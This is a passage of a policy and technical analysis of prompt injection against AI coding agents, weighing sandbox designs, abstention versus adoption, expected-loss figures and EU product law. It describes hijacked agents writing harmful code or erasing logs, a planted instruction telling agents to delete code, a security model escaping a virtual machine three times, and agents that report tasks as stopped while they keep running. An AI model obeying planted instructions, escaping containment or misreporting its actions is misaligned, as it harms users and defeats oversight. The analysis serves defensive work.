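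In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents, one model reads untrusted code and converts it into a strictly formatted description, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The agent that writes code receives only this description. That may be enough for a programmer who wants to use a library, but not for one checking it for security holes, because the description leaves out the code that would contain them. A reviewing agent has to read the code directly, so its safety depends on what else it can do.

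| | Only reads the code | Runs it in a disposable machine without credentials | Has full access to the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the library's author run a program? | No | Yes, inside the disposable machine | Yes, with the user's privileges |
| What could the author gain? | A false report | A false report and temporary use of the machine | The user's files and passwords, and perhaps access to other systems |
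| What can the review find? | Flaws that are apparent from the text | Also flaws that appear when the program runs | Also flaws that depend on the user's own set-up |
| What does the protection rely on? | The absence of any tool that starts programs | The isolation of the machine | The model, the classifier and the user's attention |

AI Now's attack worked against agents of the last kind. The agent that only reads is a counterexample to the broadest interpretation of AI Now's claim, if its file reader and the other software around it are secure. This counterexample is limited because many users want a reviewer that can also run tests.

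A disposable machine with no network connection gives users most of what they want from a review, though the review can still miss a hostile program that does nothing harmful while the agent is observing it. For most reviews, full access adds little and exposes everything the user's account can reach. A user who needs to reproduce an unusual set-up can usually copy it into the disposable machine without the passwords.

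In all three arrangements, the author of the library may be able to influence the report. Under the rule David C recommends, a report from an agent that has read a stranger's code deserves no more trust than the stranger. This matters less when the agent finds a problem, because a programmer can check the line in question. A report of no problems is harder to check, and it is what a dishonest author would want. Such a report should not be enough, by itself, to approve a library for use in a hospital or a power station.

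The report can also carry an attack out of the disposable machine. If a second agent with access to the company's systems reads the report as part of its instructions, the stranger's text passes from one agent to the other, as in the failure that Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated. A developer can reduce this risk by allowing the first agent to return only a file name from a known list, a line number and a category of flaw. The second agent then receives no free text from the review, although it may still have to open the file to repair the flaw.

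Code repairs need the same caution as reports. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked coding agent can write a harmful action into the code it produces, so that the action happens when a programmer runs the code. A company can test the proposed change in another disposable machine and have a person approve that exact change. A separate program that contains no language model can then publish it. The reviewing agent never needs the password for publishing code, but the company still depends on somebody noticing a harmful change.

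## Whether to use agents in sensitive work: abstention, acceleration or limited use

Even a careful design leaves some risk, so a hospital or a power station has to decide whether an agent is worth that risk. Three different answers appeared between May and July 2026. The cyber security agencies of five countries accepted agents only for low-risk tasks. The US president ordered his government to spread AI-enabled cyber defence. AI Now advised organisations doing sensitive work not to use agents.

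### AI Now's advice to abstain

Milanov and Khlaaf advise against using AI agents in sensitive contexts such as cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. They attach no technical conditions to this advice, but leave open the possibility of changing it once someone can fully account for the risks.

They also give conditional advice to organisations of every kind. They recommend against any agent that takes in untrusted data if at least one of these is true:

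- The agent can run arbitrary code.
- It can reach a security-critical environment, which includes its own host machine, configuration files and remote services.
- Its output goes into an automated pipeline that does not sanitise what it receives.
- Somebody uses its output to inform decisions about security or safety.

Adding a human approver does not satisfy them where staff are short of time, because of approval fatigue.

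Milanov and Khlaaf do not list which uses remain acceptable, but some clearly do. An agent with a shell tool is acceptable if it reads only material its user vouches for, such as a company's own code. An agent may also read strangers' text if it can only write a summary, say of customer reviews for a marketing team, and has no access to anything important.

Using an agent to review a stranger's code does not pass the test in any arrangement. An agent on a disposable machine can still run arbitrary code, and an agent that only reads the code produces a report whose purpose is to inform a security decision. The first objection seems too strict if the machine holds nothing worth stealing. The second is better founded, but it depends on how people use the report. If engineers still carry out all their usual checks and use the agent only to find extra problems, a false all-clear does little harm.

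The two pieces of advice also conflict. If a bank runs an agent only on code it wrote itself, the conditional advice does not apply, because the agent takes in no untrusted data. But the broader advice still rules this out, because it is cyber defence.

There is still a good case for the broader advice. Governments are among those who attack power grids, and they have the resources to practise on a copy of the product until something works. A flat rule is also much easier to follow than a conditional one, and an operator without an agent can't misconfigure one. Anthropic and its testing partner wrongly believed for months that their test environment had no internet access.

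### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 five weeks before AI Now published its attack. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text, which sets deadlines of 30 or 60 days for most of its provisions. The main ones are these:

- CISA, the civilian cyber security agency, must issue directives and guidance to expand AI-enabled defensive tools. It must also help federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure to get such tools. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.
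- The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse with companies that volunteer. It will coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and decide which repairs come first.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) must use classified tests to decide which models have such advanced cyber abilities that they count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
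- The attorney general must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Under the order, the government must accept requirements on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property when developers share an unreleased model. These safeguards protect the model from theft and leaks, but they don't protect a rural hospital whose new defensive agent reads a hostile file. The order has no provision on prompt injection, agents' permissions, sandboxes or human approval, and it mentions AI agents only once, as a tool that criminals might use. It also rules out using its section on frontier models to create a compulsory licence for new models.

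Executive orders rarely contain engineering requirements, but CISA could add them in its directives. Many AI-enabled defensive tools are also not agents with shell access.

The argument for adopting agents quickly is that attackers will use AI whether or not defenders do. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's view that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves defenders less time to patch it. A model has already broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network for $168 a run. A rural hospital with no security team may soon face attacks that only large banks used to worry about. Refusing to use agents would prevent attackers from hijacking the hospital through its own agent, but it would still be exposed to all of those attacks.

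### Limited use: the allied guidance and the NCSC's test

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 with the NCSC, CISA, the NSA, and the Canadian and New Zealand agencies. In it, the agencies told organisations that they "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". A month later, the president told CISA to spread AI-enabled defence.

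The agencies restrict the use of agents for certain tasks, while AI Now restricts it across whole sectors. The agencies wrote their guidance partly for operators of critical infrastructure. A water company following it could let an agent sort suppliers' invoices but not adjust chlorine levels. The agencies also suggest asking whether a job needs an agent, since a simpler tool may carry less risk and some repetitive work is not worth doing.

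For the tasks that remain, they ask organisations to do a great deal:

- Give each agent the fewest permissions it needs, check them at every use and let its credentials expire when the job ends.
- Require a person's approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators must decide which actions these are, and must not leave that to the agent.
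- Keep a way to return to a known good state, and logs that the agent cannot alter.
- Start with little access and autonomy, and extend them only as continuing tests justify it.

One of their scenarios shows why permissions come first. A company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. An employee from outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, erasing the record of what passed through the firewall. The request needs no clever wording because the agent already has write access and nobody has limited who can use it.

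The NCSC offers a more general test in David C's post of December 2025, which tells organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection as far as they can and then consider the remaining risk. If the system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". Organisations can apply this test by assuming, as he also advises, that the attacker controls every tool the model can call. A company can probably tolerate an occasional false summary of its email, but not a stranger occasionally opening the gates of a dam. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries, and distrusting any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

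Most organisations could follow this middle position without giving up agents. But the agencies do not define "low-risk", and the person who classifies a task will often be the person who wants the agent. The agencies also rely on human approval for the most dangerous actions, although the testers in Anthropic's study approved 86 per cent of dangerous commands. Cyber defence is sensitive almost by definition, so a strict reader of the guidance would end up close to AI Now's position.

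A more generous reading makes the guidance compatible with the executive order. Searching a copy of software for flaws on an isolated machine can be a low-risk task, even when the software runs a hospital. The agencies do not say whether they would accept this reading.

### What defenders have fixed with AI

If agents rarely repaired anything, there would be very little to lose by abstaining. The two largest public programmes are Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which began in June.

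Glasswing first gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

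Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws, and outsiders can check some of these results. As of 2 November, it had found 37,966 candidate flaws and reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). To its knowledge, they had patched 629, or about 12 per cent of those reported.

The security company VulnCheck was scathing about this record in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counts only 217 fixes, just 15 of them since early September, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger, which reveals most details of a flaw only after a waiting period, so it probably lags behind the 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

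VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number might equally be a sign of success, since the purpose was to find the flaws before attackers did.

The criticism of the findings' quality is harder to answer. Outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, found that 19 reports did not describe vulnerabilities and 6 described minor ones. By VulnCheck's account, another 9 were still waiting. Experts have searched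 curl more thoroughly than most software, so it may be an unusually hard case, but reviewing the reports still took someone's time.

OpenAI designed its programme around that problem. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that engineers at Trail of Bits, a security firm, check every finding before a maintainer receives it and help to write the repair. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives the latest counts as 2,055 issues reported in 72 projects and 472 repairs accepted, equal to 23 per cent of the issues. That is nearly twice Anthropic's share, although the two companies may not count the same things. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says the company is also offering defenders, including operators of critical infrastructure, $1 billion of subsidised access over six months.

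The most persuasive single case is a smaller one, a flaw in Firefox that OpenAI's safety testers came across. Mozilla fixed it two days before a contest in Berlin where researchers demonstrate new attacks, and five of the six entrants who had planned to attack Firefox then withdrew. Several other people seem to have already found the same flaw, and any of them could have been a criminal.

So the benefit is real, but it does not require the arrangement that AI Now criticised. An agent can look for flaws in a copy of a power station's software without having the passwords to the live station. Both companies also report that the bottleneck is now a shortage of people to check findings and write fixes, which giving agents more access to sensitive systems would not relieve.

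An operator that abstains can still get much of the benefit, because its suppliers will use AI to repair the products it buys. But it has to install the repairs promptly, and nobody else will check its own settings and custom software. The AI Security Institute's models found an error in this area that the institute's staff had missed.

Trail of Bits also gives a reason to be cautious about the isolated copy. It asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised security models, to escape from a virtual machine of the kind used to contain agents. The model escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws. The models that are best at defence are also the hardest to contain, so they should run on machines that would give them access to very little if they escaped.

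### An expected-loss calculation

The choice between these positions depends on quantities that a buyer can at least estimate. A simple formula for the expected yearly loss from hijacking is:

expected loss = hostile inputs per year × success rate × loss per success

Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to check updates to its third-party software. The figures here are invented. Fifty hostile inputs reach the agent in a year, 2 per cent of them succeed, and each success costs £500,000, mostly because the agent holds credentials for the hospital's systems. The expected loss is 50 × 0.02 × £500,000 = £500,000 a year, which is more than the £300,000 the agent saves by catching problems.

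The hospital could buy a better model that halves the success rate of attacks, or it could remove the agent's credentials. Without credentials, a successful attacker gets only a temporary machine, and each successful attack costs £20,000. The agent is also a little less useful and prevents only £250,000 of losses.

| Choice | Losses prevented | Expected loss from hijacking | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
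| No agent | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Agent with credentials | £300,000 | £500,000 | −£200,000 |
| Agent with credentials, success rate halved | £300,000 | £250,000 | £50,000 |
| Agent without credentials | £250,000 | £20,000 | £230,000 |

On these figures, AI Now is right that the agent with credentials is worse than no agent. But abstaining is also a mistake, because it gives up the £230,000 that the restricted agent is worth.

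If the credentials account for more than half of the loss per successful attack, removing them reduces the expected loss more than halving the success rate does. But they might account for less. If £400,000 of the £500,000 came from the agent wrongly approving a harmful update, removing the credentials would leave an expected loss of £400,000, and halving the success rate would leave £250,000. The hospital would then do better to stop relying on the agent's approval.

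The calculation changes when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose a grid operator's agent can switch off part of the network, and an attacker who made it do so would cause £10 billion of damage. Even if only one hostile input in 10,000 succeeds, 50 such inputs a year produce an expected loss of 50 × 0.0001 × £10 billion = £50 million a year. Halving the success rate would still leave an expected loss of £25 million a year.

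The losses would also come in rare catastrophes rather than in the steady amounts an average suggests. In a typical year nothing happens, but the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. Few companies could survive one, and their customers never agreed to the risk.

The grid operator's expected loss would fall to the hospital's original £500,000 only if no more than one attack in a million succeeded. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million independent attempts without a success. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on each Claude model. No test of an agent comes close to the size needed, so the operator has to reduce the possible loss by not connecting the agent to the switches. For agents with that kind of power, AI Now's advice seems plainly correct.

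### Stated failure rates and attackers who adapt

Safety engineers routinely accept residual risk, even where lives depend on the result. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about one in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face, and one in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who live near a hazard. Below those limits, operators must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Civil aviation regulators require that any failure that would prevent a safe landing be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours.

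Engineers divide such a target among the parts of the system and allow for faults that several parts share. They can estimate from experience how often a relief valve will stick, for example, because valves wear out in much the same way everywhere, and the failure rate does not depend on whether someone would profit from a failure.

An attacker looks for the conditions in which the agent fails and then creates them. If an agent goes wrong on one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds that input can send it every time, which raises the failure rate for that attacker to nearly 100 per cent without any change to the agent. Something like this happened when Nasr and colleagues attacked MetaSecAlign and its failure rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The number of hostile inputs can also jump as word of a working attack spreads.

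A measured success rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested and the version of the product they were tested on. A supplier could still usefully publish one, with the model, the date, the number of attempts and the attackers' resources, as long as buyers expect it to go out of date.

The hospital's agent with credentials stops being worthwhile once the attack success rate passes 1.2 per cent (£300,000 divided by 50 × £500,000). Removing the credentials raises that threshold about twentyfold, to 25 per cent, which gives the hospital more room for error in the number it knows least about. An attack that worked nearly every time would still make even the restricted agent not worth using until somebody noticed.

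Industrial engineers already handle deliberate attacks differently from accidental failures such as worn valves. IEC 62443, the main international standard for the security of industrial control systems, sets its levels of protection by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker a system should withstand, rather than by a failure rate.

The allied agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, another method that does not depend on failure rates. Researchers at MIT developed it for complicated safety-critical systems. Engineers start with the losses they cannot accept, such as a blackout. They then work out which commands could cause each loss, and in what circumstances, and add constraints that prevent those commands. For the grid operator, one constraint might be that no account used by an agent can send commands to the switches. If ordinary software enforces that constraint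 correctly, it protects the switches equally well however often attackers hijack the agent.

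## What product law requires when a weakness cannot be removed

A grid operator can keep an agent away from its switches, but it has little control over how the vendor builds the agent or what the vendor reveals about it. Product law can impose duties on the vendor. Three European Union laws are relevant: the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of software and connected devices, the AI Act on high-risk uses of AI, and the Product Liability Directive on compensation for people harmed by defective products. None requires perfect security. Their main provisions do not apply yet, so courts have not decided what they mean for prompt injection. Until they do, any answer is an interpretation of the texts.

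### The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities

From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will bar manufacturers from selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". It covers devices, software, and any remote service from the manufacturer that the product needs to work. Claude Code and Codex run on the user's computer but depend on a model on the company's servers, so the Act very probably covers both the program and the model. A free agent is still covered if the company uses it to sell something else. A chatbot used only through a website is more likely to fall under a separate directive that covers cloud services.

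The ban is the first item in a list of security requirements that products must meet "where applicable" and "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment". The manufacturer makes that assessment itself, considering the product's foreseeable use, where it will run and what needs protecting. If it decides that an item does not apply, it must justify this in technical documents that the authorities can demand. The overall standard is "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which is close to the engineering idea of a tolerable residual risk.

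Several other items on the list fit AI agents better than the ban does. Manufacturers must limit the ways an attacker can reach a product, reduce the harm an incident can do, record relevant activity and sell the product with secure default settings. A manufacturer can do all of this without knowing how to stop a model from following an attacker's instructions.

These requirements do not apply to an agent first sold before 11 December 2027 unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. A modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose or affects whether the product meets the main security requirements. Replacing the model behind an agent could well qualify, because a new model can invalidate a previous assessment even if the rest of the product stays the same. For example, attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in a browser about five times as often as they did Anthropic's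 earlier Mythos Preview.

### Does susceptibility to injection count?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Read literally, these definitions seem to cover prompt injection. Manufacturers can hardly claim not to know about it, because the NCSC and OpenAI have described it publicly. Researchers have also used it against products on sale. On this reading, nobody could lawfully sell a new coding agent in the EU after December 2027 unless prompt injection had been solved.

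A milder reading is more plausible, because the ban applies to products, not models. Whether an attacker can use a weakness in practice depends on everything around it. European Commission staff take this view in a list of frequently asked questions, which they stress is not the Commission's official position. According to Sorena, a company that sells compliance tools, the staff tell manufacturers in the list to judge exploitability case by case and take existing protective controls into account.

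If an agent that reviews strangers' code can only read files, or runs the code in a disposable machine with no passwords and no network, an attacker gains very little. The manufacturer then has a good argument that the weakness is not exploitable in any way that matters. That argument is harder to make if the agent has full access to the user's computer and relies on an AI reviewer to block dangerous commands. If a published attack works on the version the manufacturer is about to sell, as Rehberger's did on auto mode, the manufacturer could hardly deny that the vulnerability is both known and exploitable.

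A manufacturer that ships a product without a sandbox has a weak case if it relies on telling users to add one, because the Commission staff's advice is about controls already in place, and the Act separately requires secure default settings. So general susceptibility to injection probably counts as a vulnerability, but a manufacturer may still sell a product that contains it if the rest of the design prevents an attacker from making practical use of it.

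According to the same staff advice, the ban applies when a product goes on sale. After that, the manufacturer must handle new vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Vulnerability Handling* notes that the response depends on the risk, so not every vulnerability needs a patch. When a weakness has no complete patch, the sensible response to a new attack may be to remove one of the agent's permissions.

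The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance is more than 80 pages long and is not binding, although the authorities that enforce the Act will probably follow it. Thomas Murray, a risk consultancy, expects that further guidance may cover how the Act interacts with the AI Act.

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

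Vendors already have to decide which reports from outside researchers to treat as security flaws. AI Now's attack in July fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies, although Infosecurity Magazine reported that Milanov and Khlaaf had offered to help the companies verify it.

A month later, the security company Novee presented attacks on three coding agents at Black Hat, a large security conference. In each case, the attacker only had to post an issue, a public comment or bug report, in the vendor's own project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports three quite different responses:

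| Vendor and agent | What an attacker could achieve | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Code | Run programs and steal login credentials | Several patches and an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws |
| Google, Gemini CLI | Steal credentials and possibly tamper with software that others download | A severity score of 10.0, the maximum, and a change to what the agent trusts when it runs unattended |
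| OpenAI, Codex | Keep influencing the agent through later stages of an automated job | Changes to OpenAI's own set-up, and documentation telling users not to trust the file involved |

The flaws were not identical, which may explain part of the difference. But the response matters to customers, because security teams learn of a catalogue entry automatically through their scanning tools, while a new paragraph in the documentation helps only people who read it. Novee warned that organisations with a set-up like OpenAI's might still be exposed.

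Novee blamed hidden assumptions in the harnesses. Because a company can repair its harness, Novee's findings were probably easier to accept as vulnerabilities than AI Now's. In AI Now's attack, the harness worked as its designers intended, but the AI reviewer made a bad judgement. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not treating Rehberger's attack as a vulnerability, describing auto mode as a convenience feature with no security guarantee.

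This is a workable way to organise a repair team, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not make the same distinction. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility", whether or not the manufacturer can patch it. From December 2027, manufacturers must also have procedures to "process and remediate potential vulnerabilities" that outsiders report. A policy of refusing every report of prompt injection would be hard to reconcile with that duty, but manufacturers could probably accept the reports and lawfully judge some of them too minor to act on.

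### Reporting attacks that have no fix

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products that were already on sale. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available, so the manufacturer cannot hold the report back until it has a complete fix once it can reduce the risk.

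The reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission. According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Reporting Obligations*, the existence of a flaw is not enough. The demonstrations by AI Now, Rehberger and Novee would therefore probably not have triggered the duty. The jqwik case is closer, because jqwik's maintainer planted an instruction telling agents on other people's machines to delete code, and some agents did not catch it. If that had happened after 11 September, the manufacturers of any agents that obeyed might have had to report it.

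Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, on a similar timetable but with a month for the final report. An incident counts as severe if it affects the product's security and has led or could lead to "execution of malicious code" on a user's systems. This is almost exactly the harm that AI Now described, and the manufacturer does not have to classify the cause as a vulnerability before reporting it.

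These reports go to the authorities, not the public, but the manufacturer must also tell affected users what happened and, where necessary, what they can do about it. However, a manufacturer can report only what it notices, and when a hijacked agent runs an attacker's program, the record may look like a routine command on a customer's machine.

### Appropriate security under the AI Act

The AI Act's security requirements are also relative to the risk. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack. This wording could allow a provider to comply by containing an attack it cannot prevent.

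Article 15 refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which seems to cover prompt injection even though the article does not name it. The phrase also covers an attack that contains no instruction, such as a forged refund approval. Its scope is better than that of some technical defences, which look only for planted instructions.

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and most coding agents will not be among them. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk, so Article 15 covers the CV with a hidden instruction. An agent at a power station is high-risk if it serves as a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that term to systems that the provider intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A general coding agent that engineers use on the station's software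 would probably not qualify, even though hijacking it could be just as dangerous.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules. Those for stand-alone systems, such as systems used in hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The date for AI built into products already covered by their own safety laws moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This is a real problem, because a provider cannot easily show an "appropriate" level of security when nobody has agreed how to measure it. But people will wait 16 months longer for protection from stand-alone systems, and a year longer for protection from AI built into products.

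A high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its manufacturer demonstrates this in a formal declaration. Authorities' decisions about known exploitable vulnerabilities will therefore affect both laws.

### What human oversight can be made to mean

Article 14, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the other requirements. The law therefore relies on people to handle the risks that remain. Evidence from coding agents suggests this will be hard, since the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands.

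Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. A provider might try to comply with a training slide and an on-screen warning, but a person who knows about automation bias can still approve the next command without reading it properly. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

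Adding a second reviewer would not help much either. The Act requires two people to confirm an identification by some biometric systems. If two of Anthropic's testers had checked each command and made independent mistakes, a refusal by either would have stopped about 25 per cent of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.864²). The true figure would probably be lower, because people tend to overlook the same commands.

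A stricter interpretation gives weight to the word "effectively". If a provider relies on human approval to control a risk, it should have to show that reviewers catch dangerous actions under realistic conditions. It could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in ordinary work, as Anthropic's research vendor did, and measure how many of these and how many safe commands the reviewers refuse. Article 14 requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy. It does not explicitly require such a test, but a provider would struggle to show that its oversight meets this standard without evidence that it works.

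If the results were poor, the provider could still do a lot under Article 14. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, which is a reason to show them what a command will change as well as its text. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". Li and colleagues found that some coding agents could report a task as stopped while its program kept running, so those agents would fail this requirement today. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, so a provider could ask someone to make a few important decisions, such as whether an agent may contact any outside address, and have ordinary software enforce them.

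An AI reviewer such as auto mode can support this oversight but cannot replace it, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons". A provider could comply with both articles by using a classifier for routine actions and leaving people the decisions they make well. But it should not count a tired approver as a strong safeguard just because the law requires human oversight.

### Liability when the weakness was public knowledge

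The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, explicitly treats software as a product. It covers products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose an attacker hijacks an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders, and a patient receives the wrong dose. The patient can claim against the agent's manufacturer, and against the model's maker if the model was a defective component. The attacker's part in the harm does not reduce what either owes the patient. Neither can exclude this liability by contract, including through a disclaimer in the terms of use.

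The directive covers much less of what usually goes wrong with a coding agent. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or loss of data. Property and data used for work are largely excluded. If an attacker's program destroyed a programmer's family photographs and their employer's source code, the programmer could claim for the photographs. The employer would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on other national law.

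A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements and reasonably foreseeable use. According to Anthropic's own figures, users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts bypassed, so a manufacturer could not easily call this unforeseeable. Courts will also presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, selling an agent with a known exploitable vulnerability could therefore shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Most of that Act will not yet apply during the directive's first year.

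Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence fits prompt injection badly because it depends on whether the defect could have been discovered, not whether it could have been removed, and the NCSC and OpenAI had both publicly described the weakness by December 2025. The test is also objective, so a vendor gains nothing by avoiding research on its own product. Discoveries made while the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates, also count.

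A vendor could still argue that the defect was the particular trick the attacker used, and that nobody could have foreseen it. This might succeed if the attack was of a new kind. If it was a variation on a familiar attack, a court would probably treat the trick as a way of exploiting a defect that was already public. Member states may also exclude the defence, either for all products if they already do so, or for particular categories if they can justify it.

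The vendor has a better argument earlier in the case, over whether the product was defective. If everyone knows that language models can be misled, perhaps nobody is entitled to expect an agent that cannot be. The public knowledge that undermines the defence would then help the vendor. This argument has some force, since people expect a sharp knife to be able to cut them. But the directive's preamble states that warnings alone cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a patient has not chosen the hospital's software or read its manual. A court could accept that some injections will succeed and still find that an agent with unnecessary access to drug orders was defective. The case would then depend on the design around the model, which the vendor could have changed.

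### Voluntary standards and the American approach

EN 304 223, a baseline standard for AI security from the European standards organisation ETSI, offers more specific advice than either Act. It grew out of a British government code of practice and covers a system's life from design to disposal. Under the standard, developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. If they identify a threat that they cannot resolve, they must tell the organisation that operates the system, which must then tell its users. The standard is voluntary, however, and the Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards that will help providers prove compliance with the AI Act.

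The United States relies much more on voluntary measures. The June executive order contains no engineering requirements for agents, and the guidance that American agencies published with their allies in May is only advice. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that the technology policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, concluded that neither that guidance nor the White House's March policy framework fully resolves who is accountable for what an agent does. An injured American would usually have to sue under state law, and courts disagree on when software counts as a product.

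NIST has done useful technical work on agent security but cannot compel private companies to follow it. In January 2025 its AI institute reported that the best existing attack on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and a newly developed one 81 per cent. In January 2026 NIST asked companies and researchers for evidence on how to secure agents, and the next month it began an initiative on standards for them. It has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls for organisations that use agents. Such documents can gain force indirectly, when federal agencies write them into contracts or a court asks what a careful company would have done.

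An advantage of the American approach is that NIST can revise its advice much faster than the EU can amend a regulation. The EU took years to agree its rules for high-risk AI and then postponed them. But a vendor that ignores voluntary advice faces few immediate consequences, whereas breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

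### Comparing the duties

Lawmakers have four main duties available, and each deals with a different part of the problem.

| Duty | What it can do if the weakness persists | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Reduce what an attacker gains from a hijacked agent | Authorities have to decide what is "appropriate" |
| Disclosure of residual risk | Help buyers decide where an agent is acceptable | No agreed test, and results go out of date |
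| Incident reporting | Warn other users about attacks in use | Starts only when the manufacturer notices an attack |
| Liability | Compensate victims and reward vendors that limit the damage | The EU's directive excludes most business losses |

Secure design deserves the most weight because it works before anyone is harmed and does not depend on predicting the attack. A regulator can check whether an agent that reads strangers' text also holds passwords, or whether its sandbox is closed by default, which are much clearer questions than whether a model is "resilient".

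Disclosure is the least developed of the four in EU law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the AI Act goes further and requires the instructions to state the level of cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Neither law specifies how to measure cybersecurity. A rule that required only "the attack success rate" would let a vendor pick the most flattering figure. For Opus 5 in coding, Anthropic could truthfully report that 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded, or that attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. A useful rule would require both figures, along with the version tested, the agent's permissions, the number of attempts and whether the attackers could adapt to the defence.

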